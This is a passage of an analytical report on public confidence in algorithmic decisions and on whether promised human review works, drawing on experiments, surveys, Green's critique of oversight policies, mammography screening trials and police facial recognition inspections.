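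These conversions use an average. Mean legitimacy fell by about 18 points when errors rose from 10 to 20 per cent, but by only 6 when they rose from 40 to 50, so people apparently care less about additional errors when a system is already bad. If the promise of a professional adds the same 11 points at every error rate, it makes up for more additional errors in a bad system than in a good one.

Waldman and Martin expected the professional to matter less for important decisions. They found the reverse:

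| Decision | Points gained from a professional, compared with notice | Points lost for each ten-point rise in errors |
|---|---|---|
| Potholes | 2.3 (not statistically significant) | 12.1 |
| School funding | 8.7 | 10.1 |
| Police patrols | 16.8 | 10.5 |
| Health services | 12.7 | 10.3 |
| Parole | 19.0 | 11.1 |

Errors reduced public confidence by about the same amount in decisions about pothole repairs and parole. Involving a professional made little difference to confidence in pothole decisions and the most difference for parole. An agency making high-stakes decisions therefore has the most public confidence to gain from promising human review.

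The descriptions did not indicate whether the professional was competent. Waldman and Martin's example says only that the organisation "hires a professional to oversee the decision", and one of the wordings they list is "a privacy professional", who might know nothing about parole. Participants did not learn what the professional looked at, how many cases there were, or whether the professional could overrule the program.

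Whether the professional deserved so much credit depends on how participants understood the error rate. They may have taken it as the program's own rate, before anyone checked. If the program was wrong 30 per cent of the time, a professional who caught a third of the errors, and rejected no correct decisions, would reduce the combined error rate to 20 per cent and deserve about 11 points. If the program was wrong 10 per cent of the time, even catching every error would reduce the combined rate by only ten points. But participants may have taken the figure as the share of final decisions that were wrong, after the professional had already let those errors through. The credit would then have to be for something else, such as having a person who can be held responsible or who might listen to a complaint. The experiment does not show which reading participants used, or whether real reviewers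 catch errors.

Part of the 26-point deficit for a program with neither safeguard may be a reaction to the organisation openly admitting neglect. Participants read that it "does not notify citizens or provide oversight over the decision", which agencies without safeguards rarely announce. The descriptions of human decisions did not mention supervision, so the results do not show that people prefer supervised programs to supervised officials. Averaged over the three arrangements, the program scored about −7, close to the −8.72 for humans.

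Waldman and Martin's sample is not representative of the US population, nor was it meant to be. They wanted to compare the factors, and those comparisons may carry over to other groups better than the averages do. Participants had to decide for themselves what "legitimate" means, and none of the descriptions involved discrimination. Perhaps the largest difference from real life is that every description included an error rate, while DWP's promise that a human makes the decision does not. Someone who hears only that promise has no error rate to weigh against it, although people who distrust the agency may discount it anyway.

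### The same assessment from a person or a model

Confidence also depends on who seems to have made the decision. Mok, Nanda and Anderson (2023), in *People Perceive Algorithmic Assessments as Less Fair and Trustworthy*, showed 179 Mechanical Turk workers ten loan applicants, each with a prediction of whether the person would repay. Half of the descriptions attributed the predictions to a "credit analyst" and half to a "statistical model"; the assessments were otherwise identical. For each applicant, participants guessed whether the prediction was right, saw what had happened, and rated the prediction.

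Four of the ten predictions were wrong, all of them too harsh on applicants who did repay. For some participants, the errors affected two men and two women. For the rest, they affected all four women who had repaid, so the assessor appeared to reject every woman.

Before the first error, participants rated the analyst and the model about equally. Afterwards they rated the model as less accurate, less fair and less suitable for real use. At the end of the experiment, the model's ratings were lower than the analyst's by about a third of a standard deviation on fairness and about half a standard deviation on whether the participant's own bank should employ it. Participants also said they understood the model's predictions less well, although both groups had the same information.

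Mok and colleagues found that bias made the difference larger. When the first error was part of the pattern against women, participants' opinion of the model fell significantly further than their opinion of the analyst on every measure. When the errors were spread evenly, there was no significant difference in how far the two opinions fell. By the end, participants rated a biased analyst and an unbiased model about the same. Two people who had seen the biased analyst wrote that the analyst was fair.

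This seems to conflict with Waldman and Martin, who found that errors hurt humans more. In their experiment, each ten-point rise in the error rate led to a drop of 14.84 points for human decision-makers and 10.80 for the program. The experiments differ in ways that could explain this. Waldman and Martin stated errors as a percentage, while Mok and colleagues showed individual applicants whom the assessor had wrongly marked down. Waldman and Martin's experiment was also about the legitimacy of public decisions, while Mok and colleagues' was mostly about the fairness and competence of a lender's assessor. People may take a percentage as a sign that an official is careless, but take a single bad rejection by a model as a sign that it would reject anyone similar. That is only a guess, since nobody varied how errors were presented within one experiment.

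The effects in Mok and colleagues' study are moderate, and each of the four conditions had only about 45 of the 179 participants, so the finding about evenly spread errors could reflect the small sample. But the result suggests that public confidence in a system may depend on how prominent the human is. An agency could describe the same arrangement as "an officer decides, with software to help" or as "software scores the cases and an officer confirms them", and might get different reactions.

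### Developers and decision subjects

Experiments with online workers leave out actual decision subjects. In *Trust in AI-assisted Decision Making*, Vereschak, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) interviewed seven decision subjects, of whom five had applied for jobs, one for a loan and one for access to services. They also interviewed seven AI practitioners, who develop, manage or sell systems that assist decisions. The practitioners are not operators, but several have operators as clients.

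The two groups disagreed about what would build trust:

| | Practitioners | Decision subjects |
|---|---|---|
| **Transparency** | Several wanted to explain how the team prepared the data and built the system | Did not mention the development process, and doubted that explanations would help |
| **Education about AI** | Wanted the public to understand AI in general | Wanted knowledge of the particular system that they could act on |
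| **Interaction** | Wanted users to explore the system and ask it questions | Wanted to negotiate, add information and contest the result |

One decision subject pointed out that people with time to go through the explanations could have made the decision themselves. Another wanted to be able to say, "Hey, but look at this and that". Practitioners also disagreed about explanations. One observed that people trust planes and cars without knowing how they work, which is close to Knowles and Richards's view.

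The interviews also support Knowles and Richards in that both groups tied trust in a system to trust in the people around it, and most of the decision subjects said that a certificate's value depends on who issues it. But the decision subjects most wanted some influence over their own case, which a competent auditor would not necessarily provide. For example, a regulator could approve a hiring system that gives rejected applicants nobody to talk to.

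One decision subject also distrusted the combination that did best in Waldman and Martin's experiment. This person thought a machine or a human should make the whole decision, because mixing them leaves it unclear who does what. This is only one person's opinion, but it is reasonable. "A professional oversees the decision" sounds reassuring partly because listeners have to imagine for themselves how the work is divided.

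Several practitioners warned against inferring trust from behaviour. One noted that users may follow a recommendation because they have no alternative. But another said that if people keep using the product and few complain, "we can consider that trust is not broken". A supplier who uses that test will hear about problems from clients who can complain or leave, but may hear nothing from the people whose applications those clients reject.

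Fourteen interviews cannot establish how common these views are. Vereschak et al. recruited participants partly through friends and colleagues, and four of the seven decision subjects had backgrounds in software or engineering. The practitioners had not built the systems that affected these decision subjects, so the two groups were describing different products.

### Surveys of trust in AI and its makers

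Large surveys cover far more people, but in less detail. In June 2026 Pew Research Center (2026) asked 3,488 US adults how the increased use of AI in daily life makes them feel. About half (52 per cent) were more concerned than excited, 9 per cent were more excited than concerned, and 37 per cent felt both equally. The figures a year earlier were 50, 10 and 38 per cent, a difference that could be sampling error. Concern is no longer lower among young people, as 55 per cent of adults under 30 were more concerned than excited, the first time a majority of them had been.

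*Few Americans have confidence in tech company leaders* (Ludwig, 2026) reports that in November 2026, 33 per cent of Americans said they had confidence in tech company leaders to act in the public's best interests, fewer than for any other group in the survey. The question covered the whole technology industry, not only AI companies. In Pew's survey on chatbot use, 67 per cent of the 5,119 adults surveyed did not trust the government to regulate AI, and 59 per cent distrusted companies, according to The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* (2026).

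British opinion is similar. About three in five Britons have a negative opinion of AI firms, Hale (2026) reports in *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies*. Tobacco and gambling firms are far more unpopular, according to YouGov's *How do attitudes towards AI companies compare to other industries?*. In a 2025 YouGov survey, 60 per cent of Britons trusted AI not much or not at all. In King's College London's *One in five Britons think AI will create civil unrest*, 41 per cent of the public said they were afraid of AI, and 66 per cent wanted close regulation of AI firms even if it slows development.

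Results like these depend heavily on how the question is asked. GovAI's *What does the public think about AI*, a review of the research, found mixed evidence on whether people are more positive or negative about AI, and noted that many hold both views. A survey that offers "equally concerned and excited" as an answer will count fewer people as concerned than one that makes them choose between the two.

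The surveys fit Knowles and Richards's theory reasonably well, since many people distrust the body that would enforce the rules and many want stricter rules. The theory would be hard to defend if most people trusted the regulators but still distrusted AI. But the surveys do not show that better regulation would raise confidence. In the American figures, two-thirds of adults do not trust the government to regulate AI, so a government regulator's approval may not reassure them, at least until they have seen the regulator act against somebody.

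### Why survey figures cannot be subtracted from reliance

Anthropic reports that users of its coding agent approve 93 per cent of permission requests, and Pew found that 9 per cent of US adults are more excited than concerned about AI. Subtracting one from the other gives a gap of 84 points between operators and the public, which means nothing. The figures are percentages of different things:

| Figure | Percentage of | What the people were responding to |
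|---|---|---|
| 93% approved | Permission requests | A single action by one coding agent |
| 52% more concerned than excited | US adults | The increased use of AI in daily life |
| 33% confident | US adults | Leaders of technology companies |

A programmer can approve nearly every request from an AI tool and still worry about what AI will do to jobs or elections, and both the approvals and the worry can be justified. Chatbot use in the US has risen by about half since 2024, while the public has remained wary. About half of adults use chatbots and about half are worried about AI, but these totals do not show how many people do both.

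Asking operators the pollsters' questions would not solve the problem, because attitudes predict behaviour poorly even within one group. The West Point cadets and the public reported almost the same trust in AI but followed its wrong advice at very different rates. The public's rate of reliance cannot be measured either, since most people outside an operation never receive an output to accept or reject.

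Researchers could usefully compare operators and the public by asking both about the same system and checking their answers against its record. Suppose a system is wrong 5 per cent of the time. If its operators check it only as much as a 1 per cent error rate would justify, and the public believes the rate is 20 per cent, the operators trust it too much and the public too little. Researchers could also ask people how many of the errors they think the staff catch. NatCen's *How does the public feel about Artificial Intelligence (AI)?* reports on a November 2024 survey for the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute that partly did this by asking about specific uses, because perceptions vary by application. But a use such as policing or healthcare can include both good and bad systems, so no single level of confidence can be right for all of them.

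## Human review as a promise to the public

Organisations often answer doubts about an AI system by promising that a person will check its outputs. The promise seems to persuade people. In Waldman and Martin's experiment, participants considered parole decisions much more legitimate when a professional was supervising, although they learned nothing about the professional's competence. Green (2022) argues in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* that such promises do harm. People cannot reliably do the checking, in Green's view, so requiring it makes flawed systems look acceptable and leaves front-line staff to take the blame when those systems fail.

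### Green's survey of 41 policies

Green collected 41 laws, bills, guidance documents, manuals and court rulings that describe how people should oversee algorithms in government. They take three approaches:

| Approach | Documents | Example | Green's objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict "solely" automated decisions | 20 | The EU's General Data Protection Regulation | An agency can escape the rule by adding a person who approves everything |
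| Stress that staff have discretion | 14 | Canada's directive on automated decisions | People often override algorithms in the wrong cases |
| Require "meaningful" human involvement | 7 | Washington State's law on facial recognition | No document defines the term, and its usual ingredients either don't help or are very hard to achieve |

The sample was not random, and ten of the documents concern American risk-assessment tools that were already controversial, so the proportions may not hold for policy in general. But the survey does show how often policymakers rely on human review, and Green found that they rarely cite evidence that it works.

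Green's evidence that human review doesn't work includes research on automation bias and studies of people who overrule algorithms. Judges in several parts of the US frequently override recommendations to release defendants before trial, and they often treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. Overriding a release recommendation is not always a mistake, since nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if free, but the racial disparity is harder to defend. Green also cites experiments in which explaining an algorithm's output made people trust it more, even when the output was wrong.

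Another good reason to doubt human review is that agencies adopt an algorithm because they expect it to predict better than their staff, and then ask the same staff to judge its predictions. But this doesn't prove that review must fail. A caseworker who predicts fraud less accurately than a model could still catch some of its errors by phoning the claimant, because the model doesn't have the claimant's answers. Green acknowledges an evaluation of a child-welfare screening tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which found that staff were able to override many of the tool's errors.

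The main example of human review making a flawed system acceptable is *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 case about COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again. The Wisconsin Supreme Court knew of concerns about the tool's accuracy and bias, but it allowed judges to consider the scores in sentencing as long as they used their own discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the lower court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green replies that a score is useless if it cannot change any sentence, and that if it can, the court should have asked whether it was good enough to do so.

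In a case Green describes, Detroit police arrested a Black man because of an incorrect facial recognition match. The police chief blamed "sloppy investigative work", and the companies behind the technology also blamed its users. Green accepts that the officers should have investigated better, but holds the chief and the vendors more responsible because they had put the system into use. Austria's public employment service praises its job-seeker algorithm as objective and precise, but calls it only a "second opinion" when critics object. An agency that can say both can take credit when the algorithm succeeds and blame its staff when it fails.

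### Testing the premise and the conclusion separately

Green argues that people are bad at checking algorithms, and that requiring them to check therefore wins acceptance for systems that don't deserve it. The first claim is empirical and the second is about legitimacy, and either could be true without the other. For example, if reviewers were useless and the public knew it, the requirement would waste money without misleading anyone.

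Green also thinks excellent reviewers could do harm. If they removed the errors from a system that expands surveillance or entrenches inequality, opponents would find it harder to argue against using it at all. Whether that is bad depends on whether the system is unjust, which experiments on error rates can't settle.

The combined error rate makes the rest of the argument precise for yes-or-no decisions. It is easier to use here in terms of the system's accuracy (*p*), the chance that the operator accepts a wrong output (*w*) and the chance that the operator overturns a right one (now *c*):

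(1 − *p*)*w* + *pc*

Suppose that a system is right 90 per cent of the time and its operator overturns 2 per cent of right outputs. The operator accepts 70 per cent of wrong outputs, but an outsider assumes that the figure is only 10 per cent:

| Per 1,000 decisions | What happens (*w* = 0.7) | What the outsider expects (*w* = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs that the operator accepts | 70 | 10 |
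| Right outputs that the operator overturns | 18 | 18 |
| Combined error rate | 8.8% | 2.8% |

Review prevents some errors here, since the system alone would be wrong 10 per cent of the time. But there are still more than three times as many errors as the outsider expects.

The gap between the expected and actual error rates is the system's own error rate multiplied by the outsider's mistake about *w*. In this example it is six percentage points. The same mistake would produce a gap of 18 points with a system that is right 70 per cent of the time, and 0.6 points with one that is right 99 per cent of the time. Unfounded faith in reviewers therefore misleads people most about the worst systems, which are the ones Green worries about.

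The formula also shows when review makes decisions worse. Review reduces errors only if *pc* is smaller than (1 − *p*)(1 − *w*), meaning that the operator catches more errors than he or she introduces. In the example, an operator who overturned more than about 3.3 per cent of right outputs would increase the total number of errors. If the system were 99 per cent accurate and the operator still accepted 70 per cent of its errors, the limit would be about 0.3 per cent.

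Agencies seldom publish the data needed to calculate *w*. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* reports that staff in Catalonia agree 96.8 per cent of the time with RisCanvi, a system that predicts whether prisoners will reoffend. The system's positive predictive value is only 18 per cent, so most of its positive predictions are wrong. These figures suggest that staff accept many wrong predictions, but they don't show how many, because most of the agreement could concern prisoners whom the system correctly rated as low risk.

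### Letting people adjust a recommendation

In *Putting a human in the loop*, Sele and Chugunova (2024) compared decisions with and without a human check. Their 292 participants, most of them students in Switzerland, predicted how American school pupils had ranked in a maths test. For each pupil, they saw nine facts, such as favourite subject and family background. Before each block of five pupils, they chose whether to receive estimates from a statistical model or from another person. The researchers told them that both sources were wrong by 15 to 20 percentiles on average, and selected human estimates that almost exactly matched the model's. The estimate became the final answer for 108 participants, while the other 184 could change it.

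| | Could not adjust | Could adjust |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the model over the person | 66% | 7 points higher |
| Average error of final predictions | 17.4 percentiles | 18.0 percentiles |
| Confidence in their own predictions (0 to 100) | 41 | 48 |

Being able to intervene made people more willing to use the algorithm and more confident in the results, even though the average error rose slightly, by about 3 per cent.

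Participants were also less likely to adjust the worst estimates, changing 60 per cent of those in the least accurate quarter and 64 per cent of the rest. When they changed a very inaccurate estimate, they moved it less. Sele and Chugunova conclude that the human monitors failed to act as an "emergency brake".

That conclusion may ask too much of the participants. They had the same information as the model and got no feedback on their accuracy. If a pupil did far better than the profile suggested, nothing on the screen would have shown them that the estimate was badly wrong. The experiment is good evidence that reviewers without extra information or expertise can make predictions worse, but weaker evidence about reviewers who can ask questions or examine the original documents. In *Putting a Human in the Loop*, a summary on Oxford Law Blogs, the researchers say that the balance between uptake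 and accuracy probably depends on the monitor's expertise and access to information.

### The European Commission researchers' experiment

In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre asked whether professionals would stop an AI system from discriminating. They first recruited 528 people in Italy and Germany to act as applicants. The applicants added up numbers for five minutes, as a stand-in for a job. They also received a loan that tripled in value and decided how much to repay.

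The researchers then trained AI models to predict how applicants would perform. The "generic" models used gender and nationality, and strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The "fair" models left out both characteristics. In summer 2023, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals each chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs to hire or lend to. Of these professionals, 460 had no AI, 474 had a fair AI and 477 had a generic one. The researchers explained which kind of AI each person had, and warned users of the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. Participants' pay depended on how one of their chosen applicants had performed.

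Professionals followed even the AI's strongest recommendations only about 55 per cent of the time, barely more often than chance. They were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the generic one.

Without AI, professionals favoured women over men. This bias disappeared among those who used the fair AI, but Gaudeul and colleagues write that the generic AI turned it into a bias against women. In the fuller report, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025), this reversal is clearest among male professionals. The generic AI also made people less likely to choose Italians, and the fair AI did not remove German professionals' bias against them.

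The report also compares what the professionals achieved with what they would have achieved by always following the AI:

| | No AI | Fair AI | Generic AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Banking:** average repayment on a loan of 100 | 109.1 | 107.2 | 109.8 |
| Repayment if they had followed the AI | – | 114.9 | 119.8 |
| **Hiring:** average number of sums | 59.1 | 59.9 | 59.9 |
| Sums if they had followed the AI | – | 61.2 | 64.8 |

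Professionals without AI chose applicants no better than chance, and having an AI did not improve their choices. The comparison probably makes the AI look better than it is, because the researchers trained and evaluated the models on the same applicants. But the professionals plainly did not work as quality control.

EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the Commission's own summary, concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination. That is right, but the professionals may still have reduced discrimination. People who often disregard advice, whether good or bad, weaken both its benefits and its harms. Because the professionals followed the generic AI so loosely, their choices were probably less biased towards men than if they had accepted every recommendation. But they also lost most of the potential gain in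 accuracy, and they let their own preferences back in when the AI was fair.

This supports Green's premise, though Gaudeul and colleagues describe the behaviour as algorithm aversion rather than automation bias, which is trusting an AI too much. In the formula, the professionals' main weakness was a high *c*. Other designs might produce the opposite problem. In a University of Washington hiring experiment, people's choices mirrored the AI's bias, according to HRD's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*. That bias fell by 13 per cent when participants first took a test designed to reveal unconscious bias.

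An overseer could not have learned much by questioning the participants in the Commission's study. They rated the fair and generic AIs as about equally fair, even though the researchers had told them how each one worked. How much they said they relied on the AI was not significantly related to how often they followed it. In follow-up interviews, 13 participants generally put their employer's interests above their own views of fairness, and they wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI. So even a conscientious reviewer who thinks the job is to represent the company may not provide the protection applicants expect.

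### Mammography screening in Sweden

Human review can work much better than this. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports on a trial that randomly assigned 105,934 Swedish women to screening with or without AI support. Without AI, two radiologists read each scan. In the other group, the AI gave each scan a risk score that determined whether one or two radiologists read it, and marked suspicious areas for them to examine (Lund University, *AI support in breast cancer screening*).

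| | AI-supported screening | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cancers detected at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Cancers that appeared between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

Screening with AI found more cancers without more false alarms, and it reduced the radiologists' reading workload by 44 per cent. The difference in cancers diagnosed between screenings could be due to chance, but the trial mainly aimed to show that AI support did not make that figure unacceptably worse, and it succeeded.

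The trial is a strong counterexample to any claim that people and AI cannot work well together. It doesn't show how much the radiologists' checking contributed, because no group had AI alone. Another screening trial, ScreenTrustCAD, comes closer to showing this. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that, compared with two radiologists, one radiologist with AI found 4 per cent more cancers and AI alone found 2 per cent fewer. This suggests that the radiologist helped to find more cancers, but the uncertainty ranges overlap. The detection figures also don't include how many healthy women each arrangement would call back for further tests.

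Several features of screening probably make review easier. Radiologists have trained to read the same images unaided, and the software shows them where to look. Follow-up reveals many of the missed cancers within about two years, so a hospital can find out how well this works. Radiologists in the Swedish trial also gave only some scans a second reading. A judge deciding whether to release a defendant has few of these advantages. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, likewise finds the strongest evidence of benefit in breast screening and colonoscopy, where AI flags findings in images or during a procedure.

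Green's premise is therefore too broad if it means that review never works, but it is a reasonable default where nobody has tested the review. Green's proposal allows for the possibility that review works. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify it in writing, with evidence that staff can oversee it and that it improves their decisions. Researchers would test the arrangement on laypeople and then on practitioners, and the agency would monitor it after adoption. The public or an elected body would also have to approve its use. Breast screening could probably meet the evidence requirement, but the hiring arrangement in the Commission researchers' experiment would not.

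### Does the promise reduce scrutiny?

Green has less direct evidence for the conclusion about legitimacy. Green did not measure public confidence and relies mainly on what courts, agencies and vendors have written. In *Loomis*, a court gave human discretion as a reason to permit a tool, but the case does not show that the court would have banned the tool otherwise.

Waldman and Martin's results fill part of that gap. Sele and Chugunova's participants, who generally viewed algorithms positively, also wanted human monitoring. When asked whether a human should monitor algorithms that make important decisions, they gave an average answer of 75 on a scale from 0 (never) to 100 (always).

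The rise in uptake is less relevant to public confidence than it may seem, because participants in that experiment could adjust the estimates themselves, whereas a citizen is told that someone else can. Chugunova and Sele (2020), in *We and It*, reviewed 118 experimental studies and concluded that people seem willing to rely on algorithms, sometimes too much, but dislike giving up the decision entirely. Someone who wants to keep control of their own decision may feel differently about a stranger at an agency having it.

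The claim that greater confidence reduces scrutiny also needs its own evidence. A promise of review could stop legislators from asking about a system's errors, but it could also give them something specific to ask about, such as how long reviewers spend on each case. Ben Spencer asked DWP how often staff upheld its models' referrals, even though the department had repeatedly promised that people make the decisions. One could test Green's claim by giving legislators or auditors the same description of a system, with and without a promise of review, and recording what further evidence they request. There is fairly good evidence that the promise raises confidence, but the claim that it lowers scrutiny is plausible and still unproven.

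### A hearing and someone to answer for the decision

People may be owed human review even if it doesn't reduce errors. *Better together*, an article on the EU's AI Act, gives two reasons. Review can make a person accountable where an AI system has no legal liability, and a person can show empathy and consider individual circumstances. An agency that correctly rejects a claim may still wrong the claimant by never letting them explain. Several of the decision subjects whom Vereschak and colleagues interviewed wanted to influence their cases in this way.

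Error rates cannot refute this argument, but review can still fail to give people a hearing, as when a reviewer approves each output in a few seconds without listening to the person concerned. An official who hears appeals might do far better, even while seeing only a small share of cases. Green objects to relying on appeals because they come after the harm and because many people lack the knowledge or means to request one. An agency could offer a conversation before any adverse decision takes effect, though this would cost more.

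The official who chose the system, or who decided how many cases each reviewer must finish in a day, can also be accountable for its errors. Holding only the reviewer responsible makes little sense if he or she had no realistic way to notice the mistake.

These benefits may trade off against accuracy. In the earlier example, suppose that hearing people's stories leads operators to overturn 5 per cent of right outputs instead of 2 per cent, while they still accept 70 per cent of wrong ones. The combined error rate would be 11.5 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for the system alone, or 15 more errors per 1,000 decisions. That increase might be acceptable in parole cases but not in cancer screening.

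An agency that promises human review should say whether it is offering fewer mistakes, a hearing or both. The EU's data protection supervisor (EDPS, 2025) defines meaningful oversight as active involvement "that improves the quality of the decisions". Under this definition, a hearing that left the error rate unchanged would count as meaningful oversight only if "quality" includes how the agency treats people.

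## Police facial recognition: the promised checks and the actual ones

Police forces that use facial recognition promise human review in unusually specific terms. They say a match is only a lead, a trained person compares the faces, and detectives look for other evidence before arresting anyone. Because these steps are separate, inspectors can check whether staff follow each one. In November 2026, official watchdogs in Britain and New York reported that staff did not always carry them out.

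### From a photograph to an arrest

A retrospective search starts from an image that already exists, whereas live facial recognition scans people as they pass a camera. In England and Wales a retrospective search goes roughly as follows, according to the Home Office's guide for the public, *Police use of facial recognition*, and POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office:

1. **Probe image.** An investigator obtains a picture of the unknown person from CCTV, a phone, a doorbell or social media, and sends it to someone with training in the system.
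2. **Ranked candidates.** Software compares the face with custody photographs in the Police National Database, which forces share, and lists the most similar.
3. **Human comparison.** An operator examines the candidates and passes any convincing match to the investigating officer.
4. **Further inquiry.** The officer looks for other evidence, such as where the candidate was at the time.
5. **Arrest.** If there are reasonable grounds for suspicion, an officer can arrest the candidate.

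The software only finds the photographs that most resemble the probe image. If the culprit has never been in custody, their photograph is probably not in the database, but some other face will still be the closest match. A minimum score, or threshold, keeps weak matches off the candidate list. Raising it excludes some culprits, and lowering it adds more innocent people. The database holds well over 16 million images, so the closest innocent person may look very much like the culprit.

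The human comparison is a weaker check than it sounds because the software has already picked out lookalikes, and a person who studies the same two pictures is partly repeating its test. A candidate's height, phone records or alibi can reveal a mistake that a second look at the face would not, so the fourth step probably provides most of the protection.

Police and ministers have promised the public that officers will not rely on facial recognition matches alone. The Home Office's *Police use of facial recognition factsheet* (2023) says the investigating officer will "follow up all reasonable enquiries as in any normal investigation". For live recognition, a later *Police use of facial recognition factsheet* says an officer on the ground "will decide what action, if any, to take". The New York Police Department (NYPD) policy *Facial Recognition* (2026) describes the technology as useful in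 combination with "human analysis and additional investigation". The department also says it does not use matches to establish probable cause, the legal ground American police need for an arrest, according to Gothamist's *Legal Aid Society calls for investigation into NYPD's use of facial recognition*.

### The inspection in England and Wales

His Majesty's Inspectorate of Constabulary and Fire & Rescue Services (HMICFRS), which inspects police forces in England and Wales, published its report on retrospective facial recognition searches by police forces and the National Crime Agency on 11 November 2026. According to *Facial recognition technology* (2026), an article from CaraComp, a company that sells face-comparison software, UK police made 291,341 such searches in total in the year to March 2026, and 74 per cent returned at least one possible match. A possible match is somebody the software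 found similar enough to list, so the share of searches that found the right person may be much lower.

Some investigators "didn't know that RFR results were intelligence rather than evidence", the inspectors wrote, using the initials for retrospective facial recognition. Intelligence tells detectives where to look, while evidence helps to show that somebody committed the crime. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which summarises the Guardian's coverage, lists several related findings:

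- Some investigators did not always make enough further inquiries before acting on a possible match.
- In a small number of cases, officers relied too heavily on results and took inappropriate action.
- Some users uploaded blurred images, or images with several faces in them, which made the results less reliable.
- Forces had kept custody photographs that they should have deleted.

Keeping a person's photograph in the database affects accuracy as well as privacy, because that person can keep turning up as a candidate match.

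"A small number of cases" is hard to interpret without knowing how many cases the inspectors examined. If 74 per cent of searches returned a possible match, about 216,000 did so in a year. Over-reliance in one in a thousand of those would mean 216 cases, a small proportion but a lot of people for police to question or arrest wrongly.

In 2025 the inspectorate urged forces to "fully exploit" retrospective searches, according to Biometric Update's *UK police urged to increase use of FRT*. This makes its criticism harder to dismiss as hostility to the technology, but it also means that an overseer encouraged wider use before publishing this examination of the checks. The inspectorate can consistently support the tool and criticise its safeguards, but it would have been safer to inspect the safeguards first.

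The human comparison can fail, as it did when Thames Valley Police arrested a man named Choudhury. He made a complaint, and only then learned that a facial recognition system had flagged him as a possible suspect. Liberty Investigates' *The rise of facial recognition policing* reports that the force told him his arrest "may have been the result of bias within facial recognition technology". The force denied that this was racial profiling, on the grounds that officers had looked at the pictures and judged for themselves before the arrest.

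The force cited the officers' assessment in its defence, although the assessment had failed to prevent the mistake. Green similarly complains that human oversight gives agencies an answer to criticism without improving their decisions. The officers may well have compared the pictures carefully. If so, the case is stronger evidence against relying on visual comparison than if they had simply approved the match.

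### Unequal error rates

The National Physical Laboratory, the UK's measurement institute, tested the database's algorithm for the Home Office and found that error rates differed greatly by ethnicity. Tom Quinn, writing for the technology site Digit, reports false positive identification rates of 5.5 per cent for Black subjects, 4.0 per cent for Asian subjects and 0.04 per cent for white subjects. A false positive identification occurs when the software returns a candidate for somebody who is not in the database.

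These rates are not the chance that a given match is wrong, which also depends on how many suspects have a photograph in the database. Suppose that police make 1,000 searches for each group, that 300 of the people they are looking for are in the database, and that the software finds 90 per cent of those. For simplicity, ignore any innocent people it lists in those 300 searches:

| Hypothetical results per 1,000 searches | Black suspects | Asian suspects | White suspects |
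|---|---|---|---|
| Searches that return the right person | 270 | 270 | 270 |
| Searches that return only innocent people | 38.5 | 28 | 0.3 |
| Chance that a search with a match has found only innocent people | 1 in 8 | 1 in 11 | About 1 in 1,000 |

Real searches use worse pictures than most laboratory tests, and the rates change with the threshold, so these rates are not estimates for actual policing. But they show how an officer could come to trust some matches too much. An officer who has mostly searched for white suspects might reasonably learn that matches are nearly always right, and then trust a match to a Black suspect just as much.

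Police leaders accepted that the algorithm was biased but said they were confident that training, processes and operational practices "protect the public from the identified bias", according to a government summary of the tests, *Summary accuracy and equitability evaluation of Cognitec FaceVACS DBScan ID v55*. Staff would have to reject more than 99 per cent of the false candidates just to bring the false positive rate for Black suspects down from 5.5 per cent to 0.04 per cent, the rate for white suspects before anyone had checked their matches.

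The checks could prevent most wrongful arrests and still leave the risks unequal, and the summary gives no figure for how much protection they provide. Inspectors later found that some investigators did not know a match needed further inquiry, so the police leaders' confidence looks premature. However, according to the same summary, officials had asked HMICFRS to inspect despite the reassurance because the issue was so important.

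Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that some forces had also lobbied successfully to keep the biased system, complaining that a more accurate version produced fewer potential suspects. The complaint is understandable if the lost candidates included real culprits. But a longer list makes the later checks more important, because officers have to clear more innocent people.

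The Home Office has selected a different algorithm for a new national matching service. Better software should reduce the disparity, though it may not remove it. CaraComp cites research finding that the best system available in March 2025 produced false positives 358 times as often for West African women over 65 as for Eastern European men between 35 and 50. Those two groups are near the extremes, so the comparison overstates the difference between most people.

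Officers can also introduce a disparity before the software runs. With operator-initiated recognition, an officer photographs someone on the spot and searches for a match. Bot Mutiny reports that people from ethnic minorities made up 24 per cent of those South Wales Police selected for these checks in 2025, compared with about 7 per cent of the population. With such a difference in who is checked, mistakes might not fall equally across groups even if the software's error rates were equal. The figures do not prove discrimination, because the people officers meet on patrol may differ from the whole population.

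### Unsupervised searches in New York

On 17 November 2026 the inspector general for the NYPD, part of the city's Department of Investigation, published a report on police use of facial recognition. The Chief's *NYPD facial recognition practices face new scrutiny in watchdog report* describes the findings as mixed. The NYPD largely complied with the Public Oversight of Surveillance Technology Act, a 2020 city law, but had gaps in its training, oversight and record-keeping.

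Those two conclusions are consistent because the law mainly requires the department to publish policies on how it uses surveillance technology. A police force can comply with much of such a law by publishing an excellent policy that its staff do not follow. An outsider who reads the policy learns what staff should do with a match, which may differ from what they actually do.

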